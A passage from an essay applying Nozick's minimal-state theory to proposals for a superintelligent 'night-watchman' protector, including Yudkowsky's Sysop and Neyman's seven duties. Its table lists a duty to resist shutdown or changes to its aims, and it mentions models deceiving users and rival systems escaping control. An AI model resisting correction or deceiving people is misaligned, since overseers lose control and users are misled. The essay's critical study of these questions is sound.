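One reader of the post replied that the variables need not stand for fixed places. The temperature of a person's skin is a valid variable even though the skin moves, and a set of such variables might form a blanket. Demski accepted that his argument had made an unnecessary assumption, and the post's title now includes the qualification "Unless they're non-causal". He still objected that Critch needs the direction of causation to separate perception from action, and variables defined in this looser way may not provide it. The reader agreed that the simplest version lacks some account of where the agent is.

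A similar dispute exists in the study of the mind, where the neuroscientist Karl Friston popularized Markov blankets. Bruineberg and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that people in this field confuse the blanket as a tool for reasoning about a model with the blanket as a claim about where an agent physically ends. A blanket found in a model shows only how that model divides the world, and a steward's builders would choose the model.

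Informational boundaries can still help protect people, since we usually know where the people are. But this is a reason to doubt that a machine could start from physics alone and discover whom to protect.

### Smoke, lamplight and aeroplanes

A contributor to an online discussion of boundary-based ethics pointed out that it has a lot in common with libertarian moral theory, and advised enthusiasts to read what philosophers have written since Nozick before "trying to reinvent everything from scratch". This was good advice, because libertarians have struggled for decades with miyazono's question about breath.

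Nozick could not find a principled threshold below which a small risk stops violating rights, and pollution raises the same difficulty. The blog Natural Rights Libertarian describes his brief remarks on people who turn the sky "a murky grey-green" and on aircraft noise, for which he thought compensation might be appropriate. On the blog's reading, he was discussing common activities that affect huge numbers of people, not a man dumping waste on his neighbour's land. The distinction is reasonable in practice, but common activities can still pollute the property of people who never agreed to it.

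Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that Lockean theories of rights could heavily restrict business when applied to pollution, although people associate them with leaving business alone because they treat private property as sacred. A factory's smoke drifts into the lungs and gardens of thousands of people. If each of them may forbid every boundary crossing, any one of them can close the factory, and a strict protector would have to ban most industry, along with cars and wood stoves. Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, makes a similar point about mildly toxic pollution and planes flying overhead. A great many ordinary actions slightly increase the risk to someone else, so very strong rights against every infringement would leave us with little liberty. Sobel examined the most sophisticated libertarian attempts to avoid this result and found significant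 flaws in all of them.

The philosopher Nicola Mulkeen objects to the natural response, which is to ignore trivial boundary crossings. If the value of an activity can outweigh minor crossings, we seem to be weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and it is hard to see why only minor crossings could be outweighed. A Mises Institute article discusses her objection while considering whether you violate your neighbours' rights by switching on the lights in your own house.

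Informational boundaries handle the lamp better than property lines do. Light that reaches the neighbours' eyes comes in through their senses, so it counts as zero infiltration. Smoke is harder, because it changes people's lungs whether or not they notice it. Since nobody is perfectly sealed, a protector would have to tolerate some infiltration, and somebody would have to decide how much. Counting bits doesn't help with that decision. A sniper with a one-in-a-thousand chance of firing comes to 0.011 bits. A limit low enough to catch him would also forbid copying a coin toss so badly that the copy is wrong 43 per cent of the time, which leaks about 0.014 bits. Dalrymple's test based on prediction error would need a limit too. To set either limit sensibly, we would have to ask, as Nozick did, how much an intrusion hurts people and whether they have a reasonable complaint about it.

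### What happened to the plan

Dalrymple went on to direct Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that the programme dropped its plan to fund a team to build specialised AI systems, because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that they would soon have most of the necessary abilities. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* now describes an open-source toolkit that large groups of AI agents can use to produce software and other things that come with mathematical proofs.

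Dalrymple's larger plan has changed more. In 2026, after leaving the programme, he said in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that all his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed international coordination. Everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous would have had to use AI by his method or an equally safe one. He still thinks such methods are technically possible, but no longer believes governments and companies will agree to them. He now hopes that many well-behaved AI systems will form a coalition against rogue ones, using formal proofs to establish trust among themselves.

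Research on boundaries themselves seems to have slowed. In April 2026, Chipmonk's index listed dozens of posts from 2022 to 2024, one from 2025 and none from 2026. The index mainly covers one website, LessWrong, so it would miss work published elsewhere.

Dalrymple has also become much more optimistic about what AI systems understand. In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (Alfour and davidad, 2026), he argues that the best language models have grasped what it means to be good, and that this is a "natural abstraction", a concept that different minds would arrive at independently. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals and davidad), he expects independent minds to agree on valuing non-coercion. If he is right, a steward might recognise an assault as easily as the guard does, without anyone having to define assault.

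Gabriel Alfour, who discusses a series of test questions with Dalrymple in the first dialogue, thinks no human or machine has discovered such a concept. Their exchange on abortion bears on miyazono's question about the fetus. Dalrymple thinks a fetus has almost no moral weight in the first few weeks and a great deal once it could survive outside the womb. Alfour disputes both claims. So a steward that relied on its own sense of goodness would still have to take sides on who has a boundary. Dalrymple also concedes that current models often try to deceive their users.

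The mathematical definition was meant to let people check a steward's plans before it acted on them, and even a steward with excellent judgement would not give them that ability. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that he judges the wisdom of new models partly by "vibes". He may be a good judge, but rival governments are unlikely to give a steward control of their weapons on that basis.

### Finding a boundary and having a right to it

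Informational boundaries could still help a protector that already knew which rights to enforce. Suppose people agree that everyone has a right to make up their own mind. If someone's choices depended on a signal they had never seen or heard, that would be good evidence that somebody was tampering with their brain. The protector could use a definition like Critch's to work out what to look for, including in cases that no human court has considered.

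However, a person's rights have to be decided before their boundary can be defined. A fence separates a yard from the street whether the family inside owns the land or seized it last week. If the agency takes the Marlows' rifles from a locked shed while they are asleep, nothing leaks into their minds or bodies, and they find out the next morning by looking in the shed. Only someone who thinks the rifles belong to the Marlows can say that the agency has crossed their boundary.

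The measurement also doesn't settle whether a protector should treat a boundary as a side-constraint or minimise the total number of crossings. A protector that minimised crossings would hang the innocent man in Nozick's example to calm the mob. Lakin faced this problem when a reader commented on his compilation that it would have been right to kill Hitler in 1940. He wondered whether the theory needed a rule such as "minimize net boundary violations", but disliked how close this came to utilitarianism.

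## What would a superintelligent night-watchman do, and would Nozick's argument permit it?

After writing *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* in July 2025, Neyman learned that Dalrymple and the engineer Eric Drexler had been thinking about a very similar idea, with almost the same name, in 2022. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed an earlier version in 2001. He presented it around then to an audience of five, according to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post about how Yudkowsky's views have changed.

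### One operating system for the Solar System

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described a "Sysop" (short for system operator), a superintelligence that would act as the operating system of the Solar System, and later of all the space that humans settle. It would control what people may do with matter, much as an ordinary operating system controls what programs may do with a computer's memory. You could do anything you liked with the matter you owned, but if you tried to turn it into a laser aimed at your neighbour's house, the attempt would fail with something like a computer's "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but used it to argue that an all-powerful system need not be meddlesome.

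Yudkowsky arrived at the idea by asking what was missing from *Diaspora*, a novel by Greg Egan. Most of the people in it have become software and live in independent cities called polises, where they are free, rich, immortal and at peace. He did not see why the peace would last, regardless of whether attack or defence turned out to be stronger at the limits of technology.

If defence is stronger than offence, nobody can break into a polis from outside. The rulers of one polis could then create trillions of people and torture them, and nobody outside could stop them. Yudkowsky called such a place a "hell polis".

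If attack is stronger, a single aggressor is enough to start a war. Even good defences would not help people still outside them. Yudkowsky imagined one superintelligence after another founding its own polis, and compared this to flipping through a deck of cards. Most of the new systems would be good, but sooner or later one would be the ace of spades, an aggressor that swallows everyone still unprotected. If each new system independently had one chance in 52 of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among the first *n* would be 1 − (51/52)ⁿ. That is just over 50 per cent for 36 systems and about 86 per cent for 100.

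The Sysop would prevent both disasters because every community would run on top of it. Communities could set their own rules, but the Sysop would step in if someone set one up to create and abuse another mind. It would keep an unobtrusive presence even on an Earth reserved for people who wanted to remain biological, in case one of them made an AI on a home computer to torment it.

Nozick would probably let the Sysop rescue the prisoners of a hell polis. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he agreed with earlier state-of-nature theorists that anyone may punish a wrongdoer, even without the victim's authorisation. Only collecting compensation requires the victim's permission. So the prisoners would not have to hire the Sysop before it could act against their rulers.

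But Yudkowsky and Nozick had different reasons for limiting a protector. Yudkowsky thought programmers should build an altruistic AI, and he predicted that it would then choose to become a Sysop. If someone showed that the two disasters would not happen, or that a Sysop would make things worse, the AI should do something else. For Nozick, a limit on what a protector may do to people does not depend on such a forecast.

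### From the Sysop to humanity's wishes

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a different plan in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The first superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. Where these improved wishes agreed, the AI would act on them. He meant this only as a starting point. If these improved wishes were for a different AI, a legislature or a constitution, the first system would replace itself.

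A libertarian reader objected that this could let a majority override people's rights. Yudkowsky replied that he used to be a "protected memory" libertarian. He had wanted to rule out even the slightest touch without consent, much as protected memory in a computer stops one program from altering another's data. He was no longer sure of this view. He worried, among other things, that a system that followed only each infant's own wishes might never let it grow into an ordinary adult, since a six-month-old has no wish to become one.

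Yudkowsky also refused to write a bill of rights into the first system, because he expected to get at least three rights wrong if he listed ten, though he guessed that humanity would choose to add one. He argued for beginning with everyone's combined wishes because people could later decide to live under purely individual rights, whereas a system that began with individual rights could never be changed by a collective decision. This is a sensible precaution for someone who doesn't know which rights people have. Nozick thought he knew some of them, and that no majority could authorise what its members had no right to do. Yudkowsky conceded that if libertarianism is correct, his design was wrong.

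Yudkowsky repeated in *What I Think, If Not Why* that programmers should not build their favourite ideas, such as libertarianism, into an AI. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* presents the 2004 plan as one to attempt only if we are extremely confident that we can align an AI with a complicated goal. According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra*, he now urges a global ban on superintelligence.

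### Neyman's seven duties

Other writers have proposed protectors with different limits. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a "gatekeeper" that would interfere only as much as necessary to prevent anyone from creating another superintelligence. Goertzel's *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposes a mildly superhuman system with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots. The system would hold back dangerous technologies and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

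Neyman imagines an emergency in which several powers are racing towards superintelligence, war is a real possibility, and AI will go from assisting people to surpassing them within a year or two. In this scenario, researchers have more or less learned to build AI systems they can trust. Neyman would give a night watchman seven duties, taking the idea of a night-watchman state from Nozick but not testing the duties against Nozick's argument. The last column of the table is therefore this reference's own application of that argument.

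| Duty | What the steward would do | Would Nozick's argument allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeping the peace** | Stop invasions, genocide and bioterrorism | Yes |
| **Surveillance** | Watch the world closely enough to see these threats coming | Only with consent, or where watching crosses no boundary |
| **Preventing rival ASIs** | Stop or audit the training of systems that could challenge it | For some systems |
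| **Preserving itself** | Resist shutdown or changes to its aims outside agreed procedures | Against attackers, but not against clients who want to leave |
| **Blocking early claims to space** | Stop a country from colonising a large part of the universe | Mostly not |
| **Preventing lock-in** | Stop permanent arrangements such as a tyranny enforced by AI | If others impose the arrangement, but not if people choose it for themselves |
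| **Banning underhanded bargaining** | Stop extortion in negotiations between countries | Largely yes |

Neyman expects the steward to keep the peace mostly by warning people. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the steward would tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, the steward would destroy its weapons without injuring anyone. This is ordinary defence of others, and Nozick accepted that a country may strike first at another that is about to attack. He would not let the steward destroy weapons that a country merely owned, just as the valley agency may not take the Marlows' rifles.

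Surveillance is harder to justify. A reader of Neyman's post imagined a world in which anyone can cheaply make a weapon that copies itself, such as an engineered virus, so investigators would have to look everywhere. Human investigators would remember any other secrets they found, but people could wipe an AI investigator's memory of everything except its official report. Another reader answered that nobody should trust a promise to search only for such weapons, and that later governments would be tempted to use the same powers for other purposes.

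Even if the promise were reliable, Nozick's agency has only the rights its clients transfer to it, and no client has a right to search every house in the valley because someone may be brewing poison. The householders could consent to searches, and one reader mentioned that laboratories might agree to inspect one another. But another reader pointed out that voluntary inspections do little good if the weapon is easy to make, since the person making it won't invite an inspector.

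Neyman imagines Singapore buying the rights to a large part of the universe and sending out probes to colonise it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. He allowed people to take unowned things if this did not leave others worse off. Singapore could hardly acquire a galaxy on these terms, so the steward could ignore the claim and protect anyone who arrived later. But sending a probe to an empty star wrongs nobody, so the steward would have no right to stop it.

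One reader thought this duty was unnecessary because, if Britain had claimed the Milky Way in 1700, everyone would ignore the claim today, just as most countries ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided up newly discovered lands. But countries could ignore that treaty partly because they were free to fight over the land. If Singapore's probes arrived first and the steward forbade anyone to remove them by force, the claim might last for ever. Neyman is right to worry about this, but the steward's ban on force would be part of the cause.

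Nozick was also more tolerant of permanent arrangements than Neyman. He believed that a free system would allow a person to sell himself into slavery, so he could not easily forbid a community to bind itself to rules it could never repeal. This reasoning does not extend to the members' children, who did not agree to the rules.

Nozick agrees most with Neyman about bargaining. Neyman would not let the United States threaten to publish a great many drawings of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. Nozick would let blackmailers charge only for what they really give up. The same rule covers a neighbour who plans an ugly building solely so that you will pay him not to put it up. The neighbour gives up nothing by abandoning the plan, so he may charge nothing. Likewise, a government that has no wish to publish the drawings may demand nothing for holding them back, even though making them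 violates nobody's rights.

The reader who thought the duty about space unnecessary also complained that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense, because they use leverage to change what the other side does. Nozick's test can separate many of these cases. A country that refuses to sell wheat except at a high price leaves the buyer no worse off than if the seller didn't exist, while the drawings do leave their target worse off. The steward would still have to judge motives, and a government could easily claim that its cartoonists had always wanted to publish.

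### Arming, or starting a countdown?

Neyman describes a night-watchman state as one that preserves its monopoly on violence, for example by dismantling militias that threaten its ability to protect people. Nozick's dominant agency does not have this power. Nozick concluded that it may not protect its dominance by forbidding people to join a competitor or to acquire more than a certain amount of power.

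He explained why by comparing two dangers that one country can pose to another. In the first case, country Y is growing stronger, and neutral experts think there is a 5 per cent chance that it will attack country X within ten years. In the second, Y has built a "super-device" and begun a countdown. The device has a 5 per cent chance of conquering X and will otherwise do nothing. Nozick thought X may attack to stop the countdown but not to stop Y from arming, although the risk is the same. Once the countdown begins, the harm can occur without Y doing anything more. If Y is only arming, the harm depends on a further decision to do wrong, which Y has not made and may never make.

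A rival superintelligence could resemble either case. If its builders cannot control it, switching it on is like starting the countdown, and even a small chance of disaster would justify stopping them. Nozick thought that X could defend itself even against a 2.5 per cent risk. If the system reliably does what its builders want, the builders are more like a country that is arming, and others may stop them only if they built it as the first step in a plan to do wrong.

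This is awkward for Neyman, who assumes that researchers already know how to build AI systems they can trust. The better they are at building them, the fewer rival systems the steward may forbid.

Neyman could reply that countries usually take years to arm, which gives their neighbours time to find allies, whereas the owner of an obedient superintelligence might conquer everyone in a week. Nozick considered the objection that people who wait may become too weak to resist, but answered only that it is "not absurd" to make them wait if the other side has good reasons for what it is doing and has not committed itself to any wrong. That is a weak defence when a mistake could be permanent. His principle is probably too strict for this case, unless his possible exception for catastrophes applies. But a steward that relied on the exception would abandon the argument that made Nozick's state legitimate.

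### Which builders may it stop?

Under Nozick's treatment of independents, a group is an outlaw if it builds a superintelligence to conquer its neighbours or doesn't care whether it can control the system. The steward may stop such a group and owes it nothing.

By contrast, the steward must leave alone a group whose system is known to be safe. Neyman partly allows for this, because the steward could audit a rival system instead of preventing its training. But the audit would check that the system will not do anything the steward would want to prevent, which is a stricter standard than safety. A system that respected everybody's rights but was willing to launch Singapore's probes would fail. In another passage, Neyman has the steward prevent comparably powerful systems that "aren't aligned to it". Nozick would not let an agency stop a reliable independent for not being on its side.

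Most builders would probably fall between these two groups. Suppose 100 careful laboratories each want to run a system that has one chance in a thousand of escaping control. The chance that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 per cent. If people could tolerate a total risk of 1 per cent, only about ten laboratories could go ahead, and somebody would have to decide which ten.

Nozick discussed the same problem for people who punish criminals by slightly unreliable methods. He thought others could unite against the total danger, but that no individual had a right to choose which punishers could continue, so no agency could acquire that right from its clients. The punishers might share out permits among themselves, perhaps at random, but each would do better to stay out of the scheme and carry on while the others held back.

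This is a serious difficulty for Yudkowsky's deck of cards, which is an argument about total risk, and also for Neyman's treaty. If two powers build a superintelligence and forbid everybody else to do so, they have decided that only they may take the risk. They might say that their system is safer than the others would be. If independent experts agreed, that would be a good reason to let theirs go ahead, but not a reason to stop a later system that was equally safe.

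### Protecting states, and the exception for Taiwan

The steward would owe compensation to moderately risky builders whom its ban disadvantages. In Nozick's story, the agency compensates the independents by protecting them from its own clients. A country that had hoped to defend itself with a superintelligence could reasonably expect protection as compensation too.

Neyman's steward mainly protects states and leaves individual murders to the police. Nozick's agencies protect people, and on his view a government can have a right against invasion only if its citizens have given it one. So a steward that turned back an invading army would be acting for the country's people, not their government. If the government began killing them, it would have no right to keep the steward outside its borders. Neyman seems to agree about the worst cases, since the steward would stop a genocide. But one reader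 of Neyman's post asked what the steward would do if a state brutally oppressed its citizens or a persecuted region tried to secede, and whether it would let other countries intervene.

The same reader asked what would happen if China sent police officers to Taiwan to arrest people. This would be an invasion if Taiwan is a separate country and ordinary policing if it is not, so the steward would have to take a side in the dispute over Taiwan's status. Neyman's possible exception for a Chinese invasion would in practice settle that dispute in China's favour.

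Nozick denied that an ultraminimal state violates people's rights merely by leaving them unprotected if they do not pay, but this would not justify leaving Taiwan to look after itself, because the steward would also forbid Taiwan to build a superintelligence for its own defence. An agency that takes away people's means of protecting themselves owes them protection against its own clients, and China would be one of the steward's most important clients. The exception would therefore deny Taiwan protection that the steward owed it.

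This argument is weaker if Taiwan could never have built such a system, because it would then lose little from the ban. It is stronger if the steward would stop other countries from helping. In one variation on the plan, Neyman imagines an American night watchman and a Chinese one, each responsible for part of the world. The American system might try to prevent an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese system tried to stop it from intervening. This is like Nozick's case of two agencies that each win near their own centre of power, except that here the people on the border cannot move away.

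### What would make up for the ban?

Neyman and Yudkowsky would both give something to the people their protectors restrain, though neither calls it compensation. Neyman promises that the limit on other people's systems would rise. The steward would keep improving itself, or build more powerful versions of itself, so that it could safely let others run more capable systems.

Whether this is enough depends on what the builders wanted. A team that hoped to design new drugs would lose only time, perhaps not much. A government that wanted a superintelligence to avoid taking orders from anyone would gain nothing, because the limit would always stay below the steward's own abilities. Neyman also suggests that the steward could earn the resources to improve itself by taking part in the world economy. It would then compete with companies whose products it holds back, and might profit from its own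 ban. Under Nozick's principle, the steward should instead compensate those companies.

Many builders would have no claim to compensation. Like Nozick's manufacturer, a company that is still allowed to sell weaker AI systems has other good ways to earn a living, so the ban does not disadvantage it compared with the normal situation. If everybody faces the same limit, it is hard for one company to argue that it is worse off than the rest.

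The Sysop would be much more generous. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, it offers everyone alive, then about six billion people, a choice between staying on Earth and becoming software with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. If the Sun is included, each share is about 3.3 × 10²⁰ kilograms, roughly a third of the mass of Ceres, the largest object in the asteroid belt. Yudkowsky fixed the shares because software can copy itself. If the Sysop divided everything again whenever a new person appeared, copying could leave people poor within seconds. Anyone who created a new person would have to give them enough matter and computing power to live on.

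A share this large would more than compensate for the loss of almost any AI project. But Nozick would object that the Solar System includes farms, houses and factories that people already own, and that the Sysop has no right to hand these out. Equal division is easier to defend for the unowned remainder, and a libertarian like Steiner might favour it. But Yudkowsky would divide the remainder at once among the people alive on one particular day, and Neyman wants the steward to prevent that kind of early settlement.

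The first comment on Neyman's post raises a more basic problem about what to compare these offers with. When countries negotiate, each considers what will happen if the talks fail, and at present the last resort is war. If a steward bans war, something else has to replace it as the last resort, and every bargain will depend on what that is.

Suppose two countries want an asteroid worth 100. The stronger country has an 80% chance of winning a war over it, and each side would lose 20 by fighting. The stronger country can expect 80 − 20 = 60 from a war, and the weaker one 20 − 20 = 0. A peaceful deal would avoid the combined loss of 40, and if they split this saving equally, the stronger country gets 80 and the weaker one 20. The table shows what happens if the steward replaces war with one of two other rules, assuming the stronger country would reach the asteroid first.

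| If the talks fail | Stronger country's fallback | Weaker country's fallback | Likely division |
|---|---|---|---|
| They go to war | 60 | 0 | 80 and 20 |
| Nobody may use the asteroid | 0 | 0 | 50 and 50 |
| Whoever gets there first keeps it | 100 | 0 | 100 and 0 |

The ban on war helps the weaker country under one rule and ruins its chances under the other. The commenter suggested that present property rights might serve as the fallback on Earth, but nothing similar exists for space. The negotiators would therefore have to settle some of the questions Neyman hopes to leave to later generations.

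If nobody may use the asteroid without a deal, the stronger country loses 30 compared with what it could have got by threatening war. Nozick would not compensate it for that loss. A gangster who stops running a protection racket has no claim to compensation for his lost income, and a country has no better claim to the profits of threatening its neighbours. But the stronger country may refuse to sign a treaty that leaves it worse off than having none. To get everyone to sign, the treaty might have to include compensation for the advantages of being able to threaten war, which Nozick would ignore.

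Neyman makes this more likely by suggesting that the steward might settle unclear cases by working out a fair bargain among the powers "in proportion to how much power they have". Countries could then keep benefiting from their ability to win wars after the steward had made war impossible.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a possible model for a better exchange. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, the treaty promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the countries that had the weapons to negotiate disarmament. An AI treaty could similarly offer medicines, computing power or a share of the profits to countries that gave up building a superintelligence. Such an offer would satisfy Nozick more easily than a rising limit would, because the countries that accepted it would have consented. But India, Pakistan and Israel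 never joined the 1968 treaty, and a steward would also have to stop countries that refused its offer.

### Why the list of duties grows

Neyman hopes that the steward's role is limited enough that it will not decide humanity's future. Several readers doubted that the role would stay limited. One complained that the post had quietly added duties that go well beyond a night watchman's and that major powers would never accept. Another said the steward would need limits on access to space, control over AI training, a monopoly on violence, and enough surveillance to prevent surprise attacks and attempts to overthrow it. This reader called that "alarmingly close to global authoritarianism".

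The duties are hard to separate because each one creates a need for the next. A steward cannot keep the peace if a rival superintelligence can defeat it, so it has to prevent rivals. To find them, it has to watch the world's computers. People who resent this may try to switch it off, so it has to protect itself. Someone could also build a rival on a distant moon, so it has to control space. Each step is reasonable if the steward already has the previous duty. But Nozick's agency cannot acquire rights this way, because every right it has must first have belonged to some individual. Disarming the Marlows would also help keep the peace, but that does not entitle the agency to disarm them.

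Some people who like the idea also want to add duties. Goertzel would have the AI nanny help to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water and housing. *Nanny AI* reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon that making such a system safe would require solving most of the problems involved in making a fully benevolent superintelligence. If they are right, limiting the steward's task saves its builders little work, and they may wonder why they should stop at keeping the peace. One of Neyman's readers suggested that anyone able to build a night watchman might do better to build a system that maximises human flourishing. Neyman answers that people should make such choices later, when they are safer and wiser. This is a good reason not to add these duties, but someone with a dying child may not want to wait.

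Another reader had independently thought of a "Guardian AI" with a much shorter list. It would prevent people from making self-replicating weapons, which the reader took to include bioweapons and powerful self-improving AI. The reader thought anything beyond that, including general peacekeeping, would be much harder. This guardian fits Nozick's argument better than Neyman's steward does, because an engineered virus, like the super-device, can kill without any further decision once somebody has released it. But the guardian would still have to find the virus before anyone released it, which might mean searching the homes of people who had never agreed to let it in.

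## Is a protector that could stop everything responsible for what it lets happen?

Suppose a beekeeper in the valley is not a client of the agency. One night two thieves, who are not clients either, load her hives onto a cart while one of the agency's guards watches from the road. He could scare them off by shouting, but he goes home. The thieves have violated her rights, but has the guard violated them too?

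On Nozick's view, he has not. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mack distinguishes having a right from having a right to its protection. The beekeeper's right against theft is negative, so people respect it by leaving her hives alone. A right to protection is positive because it requires someone to go out at night and perhaps get hurt. She can hold such a right only against someone who has taken on the duty, usually by contract. Nozick did not think people had already made this contract by living in the same society, and remarked that tacit consent "isn't worth the paper it's not written on", so anyone who wants protection has to buy it.

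The defender of an ultraminimal state relies on this distinction when he lets the state ignore the beekeeper because she hasn't paid. He insists that the state itself violate no rights, and it violates none by ignoring the theft. He would be inconsistent only if he wanted as few rights violations as possible.

Nozick's position is consistent, but it requires very little of a protector. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he allowed people to pursue goals within the side-constraints but did not mean to imply that they must pursue any. A protector bound only by side-constraints could therefore observe them perfectly while doing nothing about a world war. To be of any use, it would also need a duty to protect people, and under Nozick's theory that duty must have a source.

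### Do governments ever simply fail to act?

In *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2005) argue that a government cannot excuse itself as the guard does. They start from a study estimating that each execution in the United States prevents eighteen murders on average. They accept that the estimate may be wrong, but ask what would follow if it were right.

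Suppose a government can choose between two packages of measures against murder. Package A includes prison, life sentences and programmes to stop released prisoners from offending again. Package B adds the death penalty. If Package B would lead to ten executions a year, and the estimate that each execution prevents 18 murders is right, choosing Package A means 180 more murders a year. Opponents of the death penalty might say that under Package A the government kills nobody and merely fails to prevent some killings. Sunstein and Vermeule reply that a government must have some policy on murder, so keeping Package A is as much a decision as adopting Package B.

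They compare such a government to an absolute monarch who has defined murder, set the limits of self-defence and fixed the penalties. When her subjects kill one another, she claims to be as free as a private person not to get involved. The claim is absurd because her own rules help determine how often they kill.

They also argue that even if we can tell a government's omissions from its acts, the usual reasons for excusing omissions do not apply to it. We excuse private people partly because a general duty to help others would leave them little freedom to live their own lives. An official whose job is to prevent murder cannot reasonably object that preventing it intrudes on his private life. We also excuse private people because a legal system could not trace the effects of everything that everyone fails to do, but officials already have to consider what will happen if they leave a danger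 alone.

Nozick would object that a government is only a group of people, and that holding office doesn't give them duties to strangers. Sunstein and Vermeule answer that officials set rules for everyone else and so cannot avoid choosing. This is a good answer in the case of the dominant agency. Unlike an ordinary firm, it decides which methods other people may use against its clients, and in this respect it resembles the monarch.

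In *No, capital punishment is not morally required*, Steiker doubts the statistics, as many other experts do, but her main objection would stand even if the statistics were right. She accepts that governments are a special kind of moral agent, but thinks the argument about omissions works much better for regulation, such as limits on pollution, than for criminal justice. A government that executes a man kills him on purpose, while one that declines to execute him may know that more people will die but does not aim at their deaths. This difference remains even if we give up the distinction between acts and omissions.

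Steiker also argues that execution is a punishment, and that punishments can be unjust for reasons unrelated to the number of deaths. If only the totals mattered, a government might have to torture murderers, or hurt their innocent relatives, whenever this deterred enough crime. *Deontology, Political Morality, and the State* notes that a parallel argument would count against requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt, since the requirement lets some murderers go free. Sunstein and Vermeule think the requirement is justified if convicting the innocent has much worse consequences for society than acquitting the guilty, but that justification would protect innocent defendants only as long as this remained true.

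It seems right that a government can be to blame for murders it could easily have prevented. If a state barely punished people who murdered African Americans, as Sunstein and Vermeule imagine, nobody would accept the excuse that its officials had killed no one. A second claim is that letting people die is no different from killing them, so a government may kill one person to save eighteen. The official facing Nozick's mob can accept the first claim and reject the second. He can admit that refusing to hang the innocent man was a decision, and that five people died because of it, but still say that he had no right to save them by hanging him.

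Sunstein and Vermeule also reply that most modern philosophers who believe in constraints allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake, and that eighteen lives for one is plausibly enough. Nozick left open whether such exceptions exist, so he could not say whether eighteen would be enough.

### A steward that knows the victim's name

Governments usually choose policies without knowing who will die as a result. A police chief might expect thirty murders in her city next year, but she cannot say who the victims will be, and sending more officers to one street leaves fewer for the others. A superintelligent protector might identify twenty-seven of those victims a day in advance and be able to save each with a phone call.

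The case for blaming the protector is much stronger here. It could not say that it had too few officers or that tracing the effects of its omissions was too hard. Sunstein and Vermeule think people care too little about deaths that a policy fails to prevent because they see the victims as statistics, but the protector could not see them that way. Steiker's distinction would still apply, because a protector that lets someone die does not necessarily want them dead. But this is a feeble excuse when a warning would take almost no effort, just as it would be for a man who watches a child drown in a shallow pond.

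It still doesn't follow that the steward must prevent every murder. We worry that a duty to help everyone would take over a human rescuer's life, but when the rescuer is a steward, the people with most to lose are those it watches. To identify twenty-seven victims, it might have to read everyone's messages and listen in their homes. Without that surveillance, it might identify only five, from what people had told it or done in public. Ignoring those five would be hard to forgive. The other twenty-two are different, because the steward could have learned of the danger to them only by searching people without their consent and with no reason to suspect them.

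A protector that could stop everything may therefore have no permissible way to do so, and we should blame it only for what it could have prevented permissibly. Nozick would deny that it violates even the five victims' rights by staying silent, unless it owes them protection. Most people would still think it had done something terrible. Nozick's theory can allow for this, since an act can be wrong without violating anyone's rights.

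### A duty that comes from disarming people

Another argument for a duty to protect is that a protector that forbids people to protect themselves owes them protection in return. This argument does not depend on how much the protector can see or do.

Suppose the thieves who took the beekeeper's hives are clients of the agency, which has forbidden her to punish its clients because it distrusts her methods. They can now rob her with little to fear, so the principle of compensation applies. The agency could let them rob her and then reimburse her for what she lost, but Nozick argued that guarding her would be cheaper. If reimbursement were cheaper, the agency's clients would stop buying protection and put their money into an insurance fund.

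This also explains how Nozick can let the minimal state make some people pay to protect others but not to feed them. He argued that whether a payment is redistributive depends on the reason for it. Someone who returns stolen money is not redistributing wealth, and neither are the clients who pay for the beekeeper's protection, because they are compensating the beekeeper for a ban that benefits them.

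The agency owes the beekeeper protection only against its own clients, because they are the people it forbids her to punish. It owes her none against thieves who aren't clients, so the guard who went home in the original story is still not at fault. She may also fight off a thief while he is robbing her, because even an ultraminimal state leaves people the right to use force in immediate self-defence. She loses the power to punish him or collect compensation later, and with it her ability to deter him. A steward that destroyed every weapon on Earth would take away much more, so it would owe much more protection.

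American constitutional law draws a similar line. The U.S. Supreme Court case *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989) concerned Joshua DeShaney, a Wisconsin boy whose father beat him. The county first heard of the abuse in January 1982. A year later a hospital reported that Joshua had suspicious injuries, and a court placed him in the hospital's temporary custody. The county's experts found too little evidence to keep him there, so he went back to his father. A caseworker then visited every month for half a year and recorded the injuries she saw, but did nothing more. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, who was four, so badly that the boy suffered permanent brain damage.

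Joshua and his mother sued the county for depriving him of his liberty without due process of law. The Court rejected their claim, six to three. It held that the Due Process Clause limits what a state may do to people and does not guarantee that the state will protect them from one another. The county had known about the danger and said it would help, but neither fact gave it a constitutional duty to protect him. Such a duty arises when the state restrains someone's freedom to act on their own behalf. A prisoner cannot go to a doctor, for example, so the prison has to provide medical care.

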